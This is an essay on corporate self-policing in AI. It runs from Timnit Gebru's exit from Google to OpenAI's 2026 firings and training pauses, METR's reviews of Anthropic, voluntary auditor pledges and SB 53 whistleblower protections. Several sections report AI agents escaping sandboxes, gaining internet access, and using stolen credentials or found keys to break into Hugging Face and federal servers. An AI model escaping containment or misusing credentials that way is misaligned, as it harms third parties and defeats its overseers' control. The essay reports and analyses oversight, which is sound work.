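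*Timnit Gebru’s Exit from Google Exposes a Crisis in AI*, published in Wired in December 2020, treated Gebru's removal as a symptom of a problem across the whole field. Alex Hanna, who was then on Gebru's team, wrote it with Meredith Whittaker, who had left Google in 2019 after helping to organize a staff walkout. They thought AI research could not ask the questions that mattered most to the people AI harms, because it depended on corporate money and a privileged group dominated it. They wanted tech workers to organize, and well-funded research that companies did not control.

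This goes further than the argument about internal critics, because a university researcher who relies on a company's grants or computers has some of the same reasons for caution as an internal critic. Gebru's next step, founding an independent research institute called DAIR, was in line with it. DAIR began with over $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and other donors, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. That money pays for a good deal of research, but not for training and studying models on the scale of Google's.

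### What insiders can see

The best reply to the argument comes from Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru, who will hold Big Tech accountable?*, written the week after Gebru's exit. Companies usually build AI on private data that only their employees can access, so in-house ethics researchers are an important check, and sometimes the only one.

The article's main example is whether YouTube's recommendations draw people towards political extremism. Academics could test whether the site tended to suggest more extreme videos, but they could not see how the suggestions depended on a viewer's history or how often viewers followed them. Nor could they change the algorithm to see the effect. When a study was critical, the company could call its method flawed without mentioning that fixing it required data that only the company had. Insiders have the data and can sometimes reach the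 executives. Amazon, for instance, abandoned a recruiting tool when it could not remove the tool's bias against women.

Brookings also found the other checks weak. Hundreds of thousands of people deleted Uber's app in a 2017 protest, a small fraction of its tens of millions of monthly users. More than 1,000 companies joined a month-long advertising boycott of Facebook, but its advertising revenue grew that month. ProPublica reporters showed that advertisers could use Facebook's advertising system to break housing law, but it took lawsuits and several years to get the company to change the system.

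Hicks takes Gebru's removal as proof that internal teams are an unreliable check and blames the government for leaving so much to them. Brookings discloses that it receives money from Google and Facebook, both of which Hicks criticizes harshly. Outsiders' lack of data is at least as good a reason to give them access as to rely on employees. In 2020, such access was mostly a hope. By early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, could run a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. By taking part, the companies showed they could grant access when they chose. The results are in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

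Google changed its review procedures after Gebru's exit, so another reply is that companies can reform. But AIWI records that many people judged the changes inadequate. Clearer rules would have spared Gebru some of the confusion of November 2020, but the same people would still have applied them.

Removing a critic may also hurt a company, which should make it hesitate next time. Several Google employees resigned over Timnit Gebru's exit, some researchers turned down the company's sponsorship, and members of Congress demanded an explanation. But Gebru was famous in her field, and a junior researcher would probably have caused Google far less trouble.

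### Two claims that the Google case runs together

Outlook India reported that the petition about Gebru accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship" and of racism. The first charge is that companies remove critics who threaten the business, and the second is that they remove marginalized critics more readily than others. Either could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

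Showing that companies tend to silence criticism that would cost them money would require counting the critics they left alone as well as those they removed. Newspapers report dismissals, but they seldom report that an engineer objected to a product, got it changed and stayed in the job. Companies don't always silence such criticism, since Google took the Ethical AI team's advice on face recognition. It would also help to know how a company treats people who break the same rule without criticizing anything. If Google had punished other employees only lightly for copying files in bulk, its stated reason for dismissing Mitchell would look like a pretext.

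The second claim is about rates. If a company has 80 men and 20 women among its internal critics and dismisses eight of the men and four of the women, two-thirds of those dismissed are men, but the women were twice as likely to be dismissed (20% against 10%). A list of famous cases isn't enough to calculate these rates, because it leaves out the critics who kept their jobs. A fair comparison also requires critics who behaved in similar ways. Nicholas Carlini kept his job after complaining about the lawyers' changes to his paper, but he had not threatened to resign or told colleagues to stop their diversity work, so this one comparison proves little. The most realistic way to get better comparisons is probably a discrimination lawsuit, which can force an employer to hand over records of how it treated other staff.

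### The dismissals at OpenAI

The closest later parallel is at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

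In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

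Korbak said that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly.

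The public record doesn't show who is right. Safety researchers can leak things they shouldn't, and a company with valuable secrets has to be able to act when they do. OpenAI had also invited METR in, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to hide the incident. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the company wrote the rules on what its staff could tell the evaluator, investigated the suspected breach and decided the penalty. As in Mitchell's case, rules on confidential information let an employer dismiss a critic for a reason outsiders cannot check without seeing the information.

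The case gives some support to the first claim but almost none to the second. Neither side mentions sex or race in the Associated Press account, and there is no comparison with how OpenAI treated anyone else.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the same months, OpenAI also twice stopped training its own models, which is some of the better evidence for self-policing. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused work on its most advanced systems and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

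According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and was caused by a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Afterwards it ran such training without live internet access, and built a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

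No regulator had ordered OpenAI to pause, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Each idle day must have been expensive for a company racing its competitors, yet OpenAI said it expected to pause again. The pause is evidence that companies sometimes put safety before profit.

Self-interest could also explain the pause, which would leave most of the argument against self-policing standing. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. In one case they had found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, though all of the data was public. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI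 had also tried and failed to hack the department's site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Lawmakers were already pressing the industry to slow down. A company whose software gets into government systems risks lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, so OpenAI had reason to be cautious for its own sake.

The Stochastic Parrots paper described harms to people with little power over Google, such as people in the Maldives threatened by climate change and people misrepresented by biased text. Self-policing probably works best where an accident would also hurt the company, and worst where the people harmed can't put pressure on it.

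The pause also shows how much outsiders depend on the company for the facts. If OpenAI's dates are right, the public heard about it some five days after it began, and the two accounts connect it with different incidents. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it alone decided when to do so, without having to convince anyone else. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that such a case is harder to make for AI models.

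### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further than most companies in letting an outsider comment on its safety claims. In August 2026 it published a report on the risks from its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the claim that misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe.

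They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

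Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during the company's checks. An employee who wrote that an employer's safety report was far from adequate might have had a harder time publishing it, as Gebru did with a much milder paper. But METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was judging the company's own account without seeing the experiments behind it.

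In October Anthropic began giving a METR team deeper access than before, much like an employee's, but it also kept more of the evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

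Readers have to take more on trust in the second pair of documents than in the first review, though METR knew more when it wrote them. This may be unavoidable while companies hold commercial secrets, but it makes the evaluator's independence matter more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. It does not say that anyone other than the company should choose them. Anthropic picked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It cannot fire METR's staff, but a company that disliked its evaluator's findings could look for another evaluator.

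### Auditors and whistleblower law

The American government has encouraged this kind of external oversight, meaning checks by people the company does not employ or control, but has not required it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, and their representatives met the administration's AI task force in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what the companies agreed to do. By 31 December, each is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

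These pledges are voluntary. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline. Companies also choose their financial auditors, so choosing one's own examiner does not in itself discredit an audit. But the law requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have financial audits, and a public board sets standards for the auditors and inspects their work, whereas the AI accord has no legal requirement or board of this kind.

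California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 as Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices matched this law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 does not require anyone to hire an outside auditor.

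The act protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act uses "catastrophic risk" only for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

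Gebru's paper would not have qualified, because the harms it described fall far short of that threshold. Her complaints about how Google treated women and Black employees had stronger legal protection, because federal civil rights law has long prohibited retaliation against workers who oppose discrimination.

The act also might not help someone in Korbak's position. SB 53 protects disclosures to public authorities and to people inside the company, but METR is a private nonprofit. The same gap affects the auditors the six companies have promised to hire. An employee who tells an auditor more than the employer wanted could not count on this law for protection, and auditors will need such employees to learn anything the company has not chosen to show them.
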